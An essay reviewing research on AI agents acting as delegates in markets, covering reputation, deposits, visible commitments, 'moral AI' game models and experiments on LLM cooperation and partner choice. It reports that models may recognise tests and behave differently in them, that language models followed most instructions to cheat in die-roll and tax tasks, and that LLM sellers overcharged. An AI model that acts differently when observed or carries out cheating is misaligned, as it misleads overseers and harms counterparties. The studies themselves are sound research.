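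Hu and colleagues add that reputation systems work poorly even for people, whose identities are hard to replace. Around 95% of Airbnb listings have near-maximum ratings, and part of the rise in online ratings comes from laxer standards rather than better service. When nearly everyone has a near-perfect score, good conduct can hardly raise anyone's chance of being chosen.

Testing a delegate before hiring or accepting it does not fully solve the problem, because recent models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them than in actual use.

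These are serious problems, but Hu and colleagues go further, concluding that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. They argue partly that an agent cannot feel the loss of its good name and may not even remember it. But competitive altruism among delegates depends on somebody who loses money when a delegate behaves badly and who can change or replace that delegate, whether or not the agent feels anything. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated AI agents, to its persistent identities, stable configurations and lack of attackers. So records can work for AI agents when somebody maintains those conditions.

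The best reply to their argument is that the reputation can belong to the principal or to the company that provides the agent. The furniture maker can change its delegate's instructions overnight, but it cannot so easily change its address, bank and customers. If mills hold it responsible for whatever its delegate does, it gains nothing by swapping the software. It also has a reason to protect the delegate from outsiders who might hijack it with hidden instructions, since mills would blame the furniture maker for that too.

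Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, when services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect it to fail as agents pass work on to other agents, until the responsible person no longer understands or controls what happens, and to fail completely for agents without owners. Ownerless agents matter less here, because they are nobody's delegates and a mill can refuse to deal with them. Long chains of delegation are a greater worry. If the furniture maker's delegate hires a broker's agent, which hires another, the mill may not know whose reputation to check.

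Companies have no bodies either, yet corporate reputation works. Hu and colleagues explain this by pointing to the shareholders, executives and employees who suffer when a company loses its good name. This explanation strengthens the reply, because a furniture maker and an AI provider both have such people.

A mill would ideally keep records on both the provider, who controls the model, and the principal, who controls the instructions. If it blames the provider for one principal's dishonest instructions, it penalizes every honest principal using the same model, and no single principal has much reason to protect the provider's reputation. If it blames only the principal, a provider whose model cheats unprompted may go unnoticed for a long time. Most of the agents in one 2025 index run on three families of models, so mills could quickly pool their experience of each family, but they would learn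 little from it about any particular principal's instructions.

Hu and colleagues would rather constrain and monitor agents as they act than rate them afterward. One of their proposals, configuration binding, would use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, could confirm that the configuration is intact without revealing private details such as the furniture maker's top price.

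They admit that nobody has settled how fine-grained the binding should be. An agent's memory changes with every deal, so a strict rule would erase its record each time, but a loose rule might miss a one-line change that makes an honest delegate cheat. The rule would probably have to single out the parts of the agent that matter most to counterparties, such as its instructions on canceling orders.

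Deposits are a simpler way to deter cheating by buyers who can easily create new identities. With the usual payoffs, a buyer that cheats an honest mill once earns 5 instead of 3. If the buyer must leave a deposit of more than 2, which the mill keeps if the buyer cheats, cheating earns less than honesty however many names the buyer can invent. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. That might not matter to a mill, but it would need someone trustworthy to decide whether a quality complaint was genuine, because a dishonest mill could keep an honest buyer's deposit.

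## Why a principal would pick a cooperative delegate

Deposits and proofs can show a mill which delegates will deal honestly, but some furniture makers must first want such a delegate. A delegate that cannot cheat gives up the 5 it could earn by exploiting an honest mill, so its principal needs something in return. Game theory suggests that this may come from the counterparty, which can treat a delegate better once it knows the delegate cannot cheat.

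### How a visible restriction changes the response

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces this idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960 and illustrates it with a bargain. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer offers $1.

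Suppose the responder hires an agent and shows the proposer the agent's contract, which pays the agent only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one. The low offer would then earn the proposer nothing, so the proposer makes the high one. The responder gains up to $4, minus the agent's fee, by giving up the option of accepting the low offer.

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a much more general result about games in which players act through agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts. In these games, any outcome can become the only equilibrium if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome.

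Unfortunately, so is an outcome where one side earns 5 and the other earns 0. The responder's agent in the bargaining example isn't cooperative, and a furniture maker could likewise visibly restrict its delegate to refusing any reasonable price for oak. When delegation is visible, a principal gains most from the restriction that brings the best response from counterparties, so it will choose a cooperative one only if they respond well to cooperativeness.

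The restriction also has to be visible. Koçkesen and Ok cite a 1991 proof by Michael Katz that delegation does not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if outsiders cannot see the contracts. They found a partial exception for games in which players take turns and can see that somebody has hired an agent. The proposer might reason that nobody would pay an agent to do what they would have done anyway, and conclude that the agent has tough instructions. This inference is weaker for AI delegates, because a furniture maker may use one just to save time, so the mill would need to see the restriction itself.

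### Two kinds of people and two kinds of AI

Ao and Wu apply this reasoning to a market where people choose between AI delegates. Their "moral AI" can only cooperate, while their unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect as its user prefers. "Moral" refers only to this restriction, not to the AI's motives.

The users are of two types, and nobody can see anyone else's type. Selfish users care only about what they earn. Conditional cooperators also get a benefit, b, from mutual cooperation. With the usual payoffs and b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by exploiting someone. They still don't want to be exploited.

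Each interaction has four steps:

1. Chance pairs two people.
2. Each chooses an AI without knowing the other's choice.
3. Each sees which AI the other has chosen.
4. Both delegates act at the same time.

Without moral AI, a conditional cooperator who expects cooperation with probability q values cooperating at 6q and defecting at 5q + (1 − q). Cooperating is better only if q is above one half. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation requires at least half of the population to be conditional cooperators. Below that share everyone defects, even when two conditional cooperators meet, because neither can tell that the other is one.

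Moral AI changes this because it makes one side's cooperation certain. When fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator who is choosing an AI faces these values:

| Counterparty | With moral AI | With unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 6 | 1 |
| Selfish person with unconstrained AI | 0 | 1 |
| Anyone with moral AI | 6 | 6 |

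Moral AI gains 5 against a wary conditional cooperator and loses 1 against a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators and nobody has adopted moral AI yet, adopting it is worthwhile when 5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6. When x is between 1/6 and 1/2, moral AI therefore produces cooperation that people could not have achieved without it.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts a cooperative delegate. If they all did, only selfish people would still have unconstrained AI, and a conditional cooperator would do better to keep an unconstrained AI for protection. Adoption settles at the level where the two choices are equally attractive.

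In this version of the model, where nobody can refuse a partner, only principals who value cooperation for its own sake adopt moral AI. A selfish furniture maker could gain from it, because a wary conditional cooperator would then cooperate and raise the furniture maker's earnings from 1 to 3. But the furniture maker would lose 2 whenever it met a moral AI it could have exploited, and 1 whenever it met another selfish principal. Ao and Wu prove that in equilibrium the losses always outweigh the gain.

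### Why moral AI's success reduces demand for it

Ao and Wu then let the mix of types change over time, with the type that earns more becoming more common. Only material earnings count here, so conditional cooperators get no credit for the extra satisfaction they take in cooperating. Their formulas give these average earnings:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | They earn | Selfish people earn |
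|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40%, both types earn more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, but selfish people gain far more because they can exploit every moral AI they meet. Conditional cooperators therefore become less common. As they do, a moral AI is less likely to meet someone who will cooperate with it, so fewer people want one. When the share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth, nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects.

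Moral AI also leaves the population less cooperative than it would have been without it. In a population with 40% conditional cooperators and no moral AI, those cooperators would all have defected out of caution and earned as much as everyone else, so their share would have stayed at 40%. Ao and Wu call moral AI "self-liquidating" because it destroys the demand it depends on.

This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that constrained AI will lose because it has fewer options. But in Ao and Wu's model, people want moral AI because it has fewer options. The AI disappears because its users keep meeting people who exploit it.

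For businesses, the change in types can be read as fair-minded firms growing more slowly or copying ruthless competitors. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that moral AI can neither defend itself nor walk away.

A delegate might defend itself with a conditional rule, cooperating with programs that follow the same rule and defecting against all others. Ao and Wu mention 2004 work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read one another can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. A delegate with such a rule would earn 3 from delegates that share its rule and 1 from exploiters, so it would never do worse than an exploiter that meets the same delegates. However, a mill would probably find a conditional rule harder to verify than a simple inability to defect. Researchers are still developing versions that don't require the programs to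 compare their code exactly.

### Partly hidden constraints and occasional bypass

A mill may not be able to see a delegate's constraint. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. It requires each agent to publish a card that lists its provider, version and capabilities but does not certify how the agent will behave.

If each side sees the other's AI only with probability ρ, moral AI attracts users only when the share of conditional cooperators is above 1/(6ρ). This formula applies when ρ is above one third. The threshold is about 21% if ρ is 0.8, and 33% if ρ is 0.5. A hidden constraint is worth less because it still exposes its user to exploitation but cannot lead anyone else to cooperate.

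Poor visibility also limits the decline in conditional cooperators, because people abandon moral AI earlier. The decline stops at 33% instead of 17% when ρ is 0.5. Better visibility helps cooperation now but lets selfish people benefit from it for longer, unless moral AI's users can act on what they see.

Ao and Wu also consider a moral AI whose constraint to cooperate occasionally fails, leaving its user free to choose. The counterparty knows how often this happens but not whether it has happened this time. The share of conditional cooperators needed for adoption falls from 16.7% when the constraint never fails to 15.5% when it fails one time in ten, and to 13.0% when it fails three times in ten.

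A slightly unreliable constraint is more attractive to the user than a perfect one because counterparties still respond to it, while the user sometimes gets to defect. Defecting protects the user against selfish people, but it occasionally exploits a conditional cooperator who trusted the constraint. People then keep adopting the constraint even when conditional cooperators are a smaller share of the population, so their numbers fall further than they would with a perfect constraint. A furniture maker might similarly choose ordering software that almost never cancels orders over software that never can. This only works while failures are rare, which in this example means less than a third of the time.

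### When delegates can refuse

In Ao and Wu's most relevant extension, each side sees the other's AI and then decides whether to play the prisoner's dilemma. They play only if both accept. If either refuses, neither gets a second partner, and each receives an outside option, o, which is worth more than being exploited but less than mutual cooperation.

This allows an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts moral AI, declines counterparties that use unconstrained AI, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would find nobody to exploit and would earn only o, so even a selfish principal has a business reason to pick a cooperative delegate.

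In this equilibrium both types earn the same, so conditional cooperators don't decline, but they can't become more common either. Ao and Wu prove that selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, because they can copy a conditional cooperator's choice of AI and partners and then defect whenever they are free to. Refusal can at best remove selfish people's advantage. This hardly matters to the sawmill, which needs honest delegates more than kind furniture makers.

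But other equilibria remain in which selfish people come out ahead. Suppose the outside option is 0.5 and 40% of people are conditional cooperators. In one equilibrium, everyone accepts everyone, so the right to refuse changes nothing. Moral AI's users accept unconstrained delegates because one in six of those delegates belongs to a conditional cooperator, who will cooperate with them. A one-in-six chance of something they value at 6 is worth 1 to them, more than the outside option of 0.5. The selfish majority still earns 2.12, while the conditional cooperators earn 1.31.

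This can still happen when the outside option is better. If declining is worth 1.5, people with unconstrained AI refuse one another because mutual defection would bring them only 1. But half of the conditional cooperators may still use moral AI and accept everyone, in which case selfish people earn 2.2 on average and conditional cooperators earn 1.5.

Refusal can even hurt conditional cooperators who would have been safe without it. Suppose they make up 10% of the population and the outside option is 0.5. Without refusal, none of them would adopt moral AI, everyone would earn 1, and their share would hold steady. With refusal, there is an equilibrium in which they all adopt moral AI and decline everybody else. They prefer this because they value each cooperative deal at 6. But such deals are rare, so conditional cooperators earn 0.75 while selfish people earn 0.95, and the conditional cooperators'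 share falls.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on what counterparties infer from an unconstrained AI. Universal adoption lasts only if they assume that anyone whose AI lacks the constraint intends to cheat. If they instead think some unconstrained delegates are harmless, they may accept them all, including exploiters. Ao and Wu leave open which equilibrium a real market would reach.

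A marketplace could make principals use constrained delegates by admitting no others. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for interventions like this because principals who each choose the best agent for themselves can all end up worse off. In one of their invented examples, two firms bargain through AI agents, and one firm can add a pricing tool that shifts bargaining power its way. Without a ban on the tool, each firm earns 3.90, although both would earn more with better models and no tool. A ban raises their combined earnings from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers those of the firm that loses the tool to 3.85. A principal may therefore oppose a rule that benefits the market as a whole.

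### The share that refusal needs

Without such a rule, cooperative delegates have to do well enough on their own to attract principals. The calculation below is the author's own, but Ao and Wu derive the same threshold as the point where selfish principals start to prefer moral AI.

Suppose cooperative delegates accept only one another, and the rest defect on each other. If x is now the share of cooperative delegates, pairs form at random and nobody gets a second partner, average earnings per encounter are:

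- cooperative delegate: xR + (1 − x)o
- exploitative delegate: xo + (1 − x)P

If the outside option o is worth less than P, the cooperative delegate earns more once x is above (P − o)/(R + P − 2o). With the usual payoffs, this threshold is one quarter when o is 0 and one sixth when o is 0.5.

| Share of cooperative delegates | Cooperative earns (o = 0) | Exploitative earns (o = 0) | Cooperative earns (o = 0.5) | Exploitative earns (o = 0.5) |
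|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Refusal therefore creates a tipping point in the unraveling market. Principals who compare quarterly results will still drop their cooperative delegates below that point, but above it they will drop their exploitative ones, even if they care only about profit.

The threshold falls as the outside option improves, because when cooperative delegates are rare, each one turns most others away and gets most of its payoff from the outside option. Once declining is worth as much as mutual defection, cooperative delegates do better however few they are. At o = 0, refusing a known exploiter denies the exploiter its 5 but gains the delegate nothing directly, since being exploited also brings it 0.

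The threshold rises if cooperative delegates sometimes mistake exploiters for cooperators. With an outside option of 0.5, it rises from about 17% with no mistakes to 21% if they misidentify one exploiter in ten, 27% at one in five, and 75% at one in two. If they misidentify more than about 56% of exploiters, exploitation earns more even when almost every other delegate is cooperative.

Refusal can therefore sustain cooperation once it is common, but it cannot help a lone honest delegate whose outside option is poor. The threshold applies to the share of cooperative delegates among those a delegate meets, so cooperative delegates could pass it early on a marketplace of their own. An AI provider with a large market share might also get them past it by building the constraint into its standard purchasing agent. Both routes seem plausible, but neither has been tried in this work.

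### What competitive altruism would add

Ao and Wu's model includes a simple form of partner choice but captures little of competitive altruism. It leaves out rematching, choice among several candidates, and differences in generosity among cooperative delegates.

Rematching would make refusal far more powerful. Suppose a delegate that fails to agree with one partner can try another, and each failed attempt lowers its payoff by 0.1. If the pool of partners has the same mix as the whole market, cooperative delegates come out ahead once they make up about 5% of the pool. If each failure lowers the payoff by 0.5, they need to make up about 19%. Exploiters can search too, but if everyone can identify them, only other exploiters will agree to work with them. In practice the threshold would be somewhat higher, because cooperative delegates would pair up and leave, making up a smaller share of the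 remaining pool.

Choosing among several candidates has a similar effect. If 10% of buyers are cooperative, a mill has a 10% chance of finding a cooperative one if it meets one buyer, but a 27% chance if it compares three. A cooperative buyer also gains more from being visibly cooperative, because the mill will pick it over two rivals rather than just accept it.

Degrees of generosity matter most once the constraint is common. Moral AI either rules out defection or doesn't, so once every delegate has it, principals have no reason to offer more, as with the good-or-bad records in Roberts's simulations. If mills could also compare how quickly delegates pay or how they settle disputes over quality, principals would have a reason to go beyond the minimum. They could also overbid, which can't happen when cooperation is all or nothing.

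### What principals choose in experiments

The argument so far assumes that principals know what each delegate would earn them. Experiments suggest that real principals are often tempted by dishonest delegates, judge delegates poorly and dislike giving up control.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested the temptation with die rolls. People saw ten rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others passed the job to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

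| How people instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from lies without telling the program to lie. Similarly, a furniture maker that tells its delegate only to cut the cost of oak can benefit from false complaints without asking for them. The furniture maker could not stay conveniently ignorant if its delegate openly ruled out such complaints.

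When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty. In the die-roll task, they did not clearly ask for more dishonesty from a machine than from another person. But across that task and a second one about tax evasion, language models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat fully, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for human agents. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions worked best at preventing cheating.

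In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is the closest evidence on how principals would choose delegates, and it suggests they would not favor cooperative ones. But the agents only reported die rolls, so there was no counterparty who could see an agent's record and refuse to deal with it. A dishonest agent therefore earned more money without losing any business. The principals behaved much as Ao and Wu's selfish types do when there is no right to refuse.

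Even if honesty did earn more, principals would have to notice that it did. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an AI agent that followed their written instructions and one that learned from their past choices. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But when the two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% of people picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing. They were judging how well an agent matched their own preferences, and a furniture maker would probably find it even harder to tell how much business its delegate's honesty had brought in.

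*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people would use a capable negotiator at all. In the study, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each group played one game with access to an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the players' own plans, and one with a delegate that acted without needing their approval. The same language model powered all three, and it had outperformed human traders in simulations.

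When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. Participants who had a delegate used it for just under half of their offers. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gains, because people who kept control often ignored or weakened the AI's proposals. The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak, since the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Participants had not been told how well the AI performed, so their reluctance to delegate may partly reflect reasonable doubt about it.

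In games with a delegate available, people who never used it for an offer earned slightly more than those who did, so the gains did not go mainly to those who delegated. The non-users may simply have been better traders, but a principal could reasonably hesitate to adopt a delegate whose good proposals mostly help others. Under competitive altruism, that principal would gain better partners in return. That could not happen in these games because Zhu and colleagues hid who was using AI. For the same reason, delegating could not work as a visible commitment.

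Another difficulty is that people want to stay in control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, who were often happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight or the final decision. This is sensible protection against mistakes, but a furniture maker that can overrule its delegate can also cancel an order the delegate promised to honor. To make the promise credible, the maker would have to give up the power to cancel the order, though it could perhaps keep others, such as setting a spending limit.

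*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which giving up control helped. People bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed beforehand. In games where a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss, groups that used agents succeeded more often, apparently because participants could not abandon their plan in response to others. Even so, most participants in the target games said they would rather play for themselves next time. Han and colleagues suggest this may be because individual earnings varied widely.

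An AI delegate may also get worse deals for its principal simply because others know it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three, where any two could agree on how to divide 12 points. The researchers labeled some players as AI, although humans made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than those with the human label. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the agreements they joined.

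The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so concern for that person did not clearly reduce it. The label did not indicate whether the AI was honest or constrained, and a reliable promise to cooperate might well have offset the penalty. But when a furniture maker deals with human-run mills, its delegate's honesty may have to make up for this penalty before it brings any advantage.

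## How AI agents choose among partners

If the sawmill also uses an AI agent, that agent may decide which furniture makers get the mill's oak. An honest purchasing delegate then gains an advantage only if the mill's agent notices and prefers honesty. Researchers have put language models in several similar positions, but most experiments cover only part of what competitive altruism requires. Some showed agents records of past behavior without letting them choose partners, while others offered a choice but little information about what the candidates had done.

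### Whether agents reward a good record

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximize its own points. Without any of these methods, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always defected.

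In the reputation condition, agents got a new random partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, so an agent could tell whether a defection was a response to a cheat. In the repeated-play condition, agents kept the same partner throughout. In two further conditions, agents first voted on an arrangement for their game, either a mediator that would play for everyone who delegated to it or a contract that moved payments between players depending on what they did.

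The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually moved to the models that earned the most.

| Condition | Even mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
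| Random partners, partner's record | 32% | not calculated |
| Random partners, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The first row shows a small case of unraveling. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games and earned the least, so users switched away from it and average earnings fell. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, the same switching made cooperation almost universal.

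On average, reputation helped much less than repeated play, but its effect varied a lot between games. It worked best in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In that game, agents achieved 67% of the possible gain with the simpler records, compared with 9% without any arrangement and 89% under repeated play. Records made no useful difference in a game where two sellers could undercut each other's prices.

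Tewolde and colleagues suggest that agents may get away with free-riding more easily when partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative agents can spoil everyone's interactions. The models also don't seem to have tried to protect their own records. An agent trying to protect its record would cooperate more when it expected more rounds in which to benefit. But in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the simpler records achieved 54% of the possible gain when each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, and only 32% when the chance was 90%.

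The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A bad record still hurt, as models defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time. But if a good record earns less cooperation than no record, a furniture maker could do better by renaming its delegate before every deal than by having it deal honestly for years.

That reading may be too pessimistic. All the agents started together, so partners without a history existed only in the first round. The models may have become less trusting as defections accumulated, regardless of what their current partner had done. Adding new agents in later rounds would distinguish between the two explanations.

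Agents could not choose, refuse or leave a partner in any of the conditions. An agent that met a known defector could protect itself only by defecting too, and in the simpler version its next partner saw that it had defected but not why. Random pairing caused the same problem in Roberts's simulations, where cooperation rose sharply once individuals could choose whom to help. The weak results for reputation are therefore little evidence of how it would work in a market where the mill's agent can turn buyers away.

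### Dropping bad partners and looking for better ones

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents something closer to a choice between partners. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models. Agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names and had a history of ten rounds in which everyone divided points among the others. Each agent then had ten points to divide between a member of its own group and an outsider, and could keep some or all of them.

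In one test, Chen wrote the history so that the group member had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favored the outsider by 1.3 to 8.9 points, but the four smallest favored the member of their own group. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also favored the outsider, by more than 4 points, while Haiku 4.5 treated the two about equally.

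The outsider had been generous to the agent itself, so this could be ordinary reciprocity. Another test shows that agents also respond to how someone treats others. When the history showed that a member of an agent's group had cheated in a tournament, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave that member almost nothing. On 14 models, nearly all agents gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

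Agents were also willing to give up points to leave their group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 92% to 100% of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to change groups after two members of their own group had targeted them for five rounds. On most models, no agents gave up points to leave when nothing had gone wrong.

But agents that were treated well rarely looked for something better. In a version with rich and poor groups, Chen offered agents a free move to another group 2,304 times. Agents on eight models accepted none of these offers, and on six others they accepted at most 10%. They usually said their own group had treated them well. This suggests that a mill's agent might stay with a satisfactory buyer without checking whether a rival would treat the mill better. It doesn't show that agents would turn down better terms, because a richer group was not necessarily more generous. A rival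 might have to approach the agent directly, which worked on some models. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded 93% of GPT-4o agents to move, but at most 3% of agents on six other models.

Mistreating an agent didn't automatically help its other potential partners, either. On most models, agents betrayed by their own group kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving them to outsiders. On 12 of the 15 models, they also gave much less to uninvolved members of their own group. Competitive altruism depends on choosers moving their business from cheats to honest rivals. If one furniture maker cheats a mill and the mill's agent becomes wary of all furniture makers, the honest ones lose business too.

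Honest rivals might be able to repair some of that damage. Chen compared an apology from the offenders, the return of the points they took, and a public reprimand by the rest of the group. The reprimand restored agents' attachment to their group best on 14 of the 15 models. On GPT-5.6 Terra, agents eventually favored their own group over outsiders by 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

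In both Chen's experiments and CoopEval, the researchers supplied the records, so no agent had to decide whether to believe gossip, which people in the Valencia experiment often falsified. A mill's agent that hears about a buyer from a competing buyer would have to make that decision.

### Which traits get an agent picked

A mill's agent may have no record to go on, only a candidate's description of itself. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such descriptions matter. In each of 375 trials, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and picked one of six candidates to work with. The agent was told that the candidates had identical capability, tools, speed and cost. The candidates differed only in a short personality profile, which gave each a strength and a drawback.

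In the 150 trials where the choosing agent had no assigned personality, it picked as follows:

| Candidate's main trait | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% |
| Open to new ideas | 22.0% |
| Neurotic (vigilant about risks) | 9.3% |
| Extraverted | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% |
| No marked trait | 0% |

The choice depended heavily on the task. Agents chose the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly all of the planning and problem-solving tasks. In the other 225 trials, the choosing agent also had a personality and tended to pick a candidate with different strengths. Conscientious agents chose a conscientious partner only 28.9% of the time.

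No agent in either part of the experiment picked the agreeable candidate, whose profile described it as "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating." This is limited evidence about how cooperative delegates would fare, because an agreeable candidate won't necessarily deal honestly when it could gain by cheating. The profile also described the candidate as reluctant to disagree, which is a drawback in a colleague. The tasks, such as planning a company's entry into the Japanese market, gave candidates no opportunity to exploit the agent that picked them. The conscientious candidate, which "reliably finishes what it starts", is arguably closer to what the mill wants in a customer.

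A few sentences of description moved a candidate's share from 0% to 100% on some tasks, even though the instructions ruled out any difference in ability. Wang and colleagues warn that the wording of profiles in agent marketplaces could steer business to agents regardless of their quality. A dishonest delegate can copy such a description as easily as it can copy an honest tone. Wang and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, and stronger models might be less influenced by such descriptions.

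### How many offers an agent compares

Even an agent that values fair dealing gives buyers little reason to improve their offers if it doesn't compare them. Suppose three furniture makers make acceptable offers, which reach the mill's agent in random order. If the offers are equally good, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. One furniture maker then considers improving its offer so that it is the best of the three. If the contract is worth 10, the break-even rule gives the most that this improvement can be worth:

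| Offers the mill's agent compares | Chance that the best offer wins | Most that being best is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 33% | 0 |
| The first two | 67% | 3.3 |
| All three | 100% | 6.7 |

If the mill's agent takes the first acceptable offer, buyers have no reason to be more generous than its minimum requires, so they would compete to answer first instead. This could happen even if the agent strictly enforced its minimum and never dealt with a known cheat.

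Software can compare offers with little effort, but an agent may still stop comparing early because its instructions favor speed or because it must question each candidate separately. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces an open-source simulated market suited to studying this behavior. Agents for customers and businesses must find one another, make inquiries, possibly negotiate, and complete a transaction. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' agents saw all six candidates at once, which made comparison unusually easy.

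Comparing partners more closely doesn't always benefit buyers, because very selective agents can push generosity past the efficient level. But in a market at risk of unraveling, agents that barely compare partners are probably the more urgent problem.

### Buyers that choose on price

Agents may also compare offers carefully but use the wrong criteria. Economists study an extreme version of this problem in markets for credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. For example, a car owner may not know whether the car needs a new gearbox or only a small repair.

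Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, simulated such a market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. Both studies had the same basic rules:

1. Four sellers each post a price for a small repair and a price for a big one.
2. Four buyers see all the prices, and each picks a seller or stays out of the market and earns 1.6. Each buyer has an even chance of needing the big repair.
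3. The seller learns what the buyer needs and chooses a repair. The small one costs the seller 2 and the big one costs 6. The big repair fixes either problem, but the small one fixes only a small problem.
4. The seller charges one of its two prices, and can charge for a big repair after doing a small one. The buyer gains 10 if the repair works and nothing if it doesn't, but pays either way.

When buyers and sellers met only once, the Claude buyers never bought anything, with good reason, since sellers without special instructions tended to cheat. When a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem, every buyer bought. Liability also produced full trade with GPT-5.1, although sellers in both studies generally still overcharged. Enforceable rules helped these agents more reliably than trust did, as in CoopEval, where contracts and mediators worked better than records.

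In the longer markets, sellers cut their prices over the first few rounds and most GPT-5.1 buyers started buying. Erlei and Meub varied whether buyers could recognize sellers and what instructions the sellers received. The table shows how often sellers did the small repair when the buyer needed the big one, and what buyers earned per round. The last row comes from an earlier experiment with people.

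| Sellers' instructions | Withheld the big repair: anonymous | Withheld the big repair: recognizable | Buyer earned: anonymous | Buyer earned: recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 86.7% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| Maximize own earnings | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| Care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| Maximize joint earnings | 6.4% | 3.4% | 6.23 | 6.42 |
| (Human sellers) | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

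Sellers without special instructions were somewhat more honest when buyers could recognize them, but sellers told to maximize their own earnings were not. Buyers kept returning to the earnings-maximizing sellers because their prices were low, even though these buyers earned 0.87 per round, about half of what they would have made by staying out. At the average price of about 4.1, a repair that works half the time leaves the buyer with about 0.9.

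The evidence from these markets is limited because reputation was private. A buyer could remember how a seller had treated it but could not see how the seller had treated others, so an honest repair could impress only one buyer. Cheated buyers could still have gone elsewhere, but they mostly didn't use that power to make sellers more honest.

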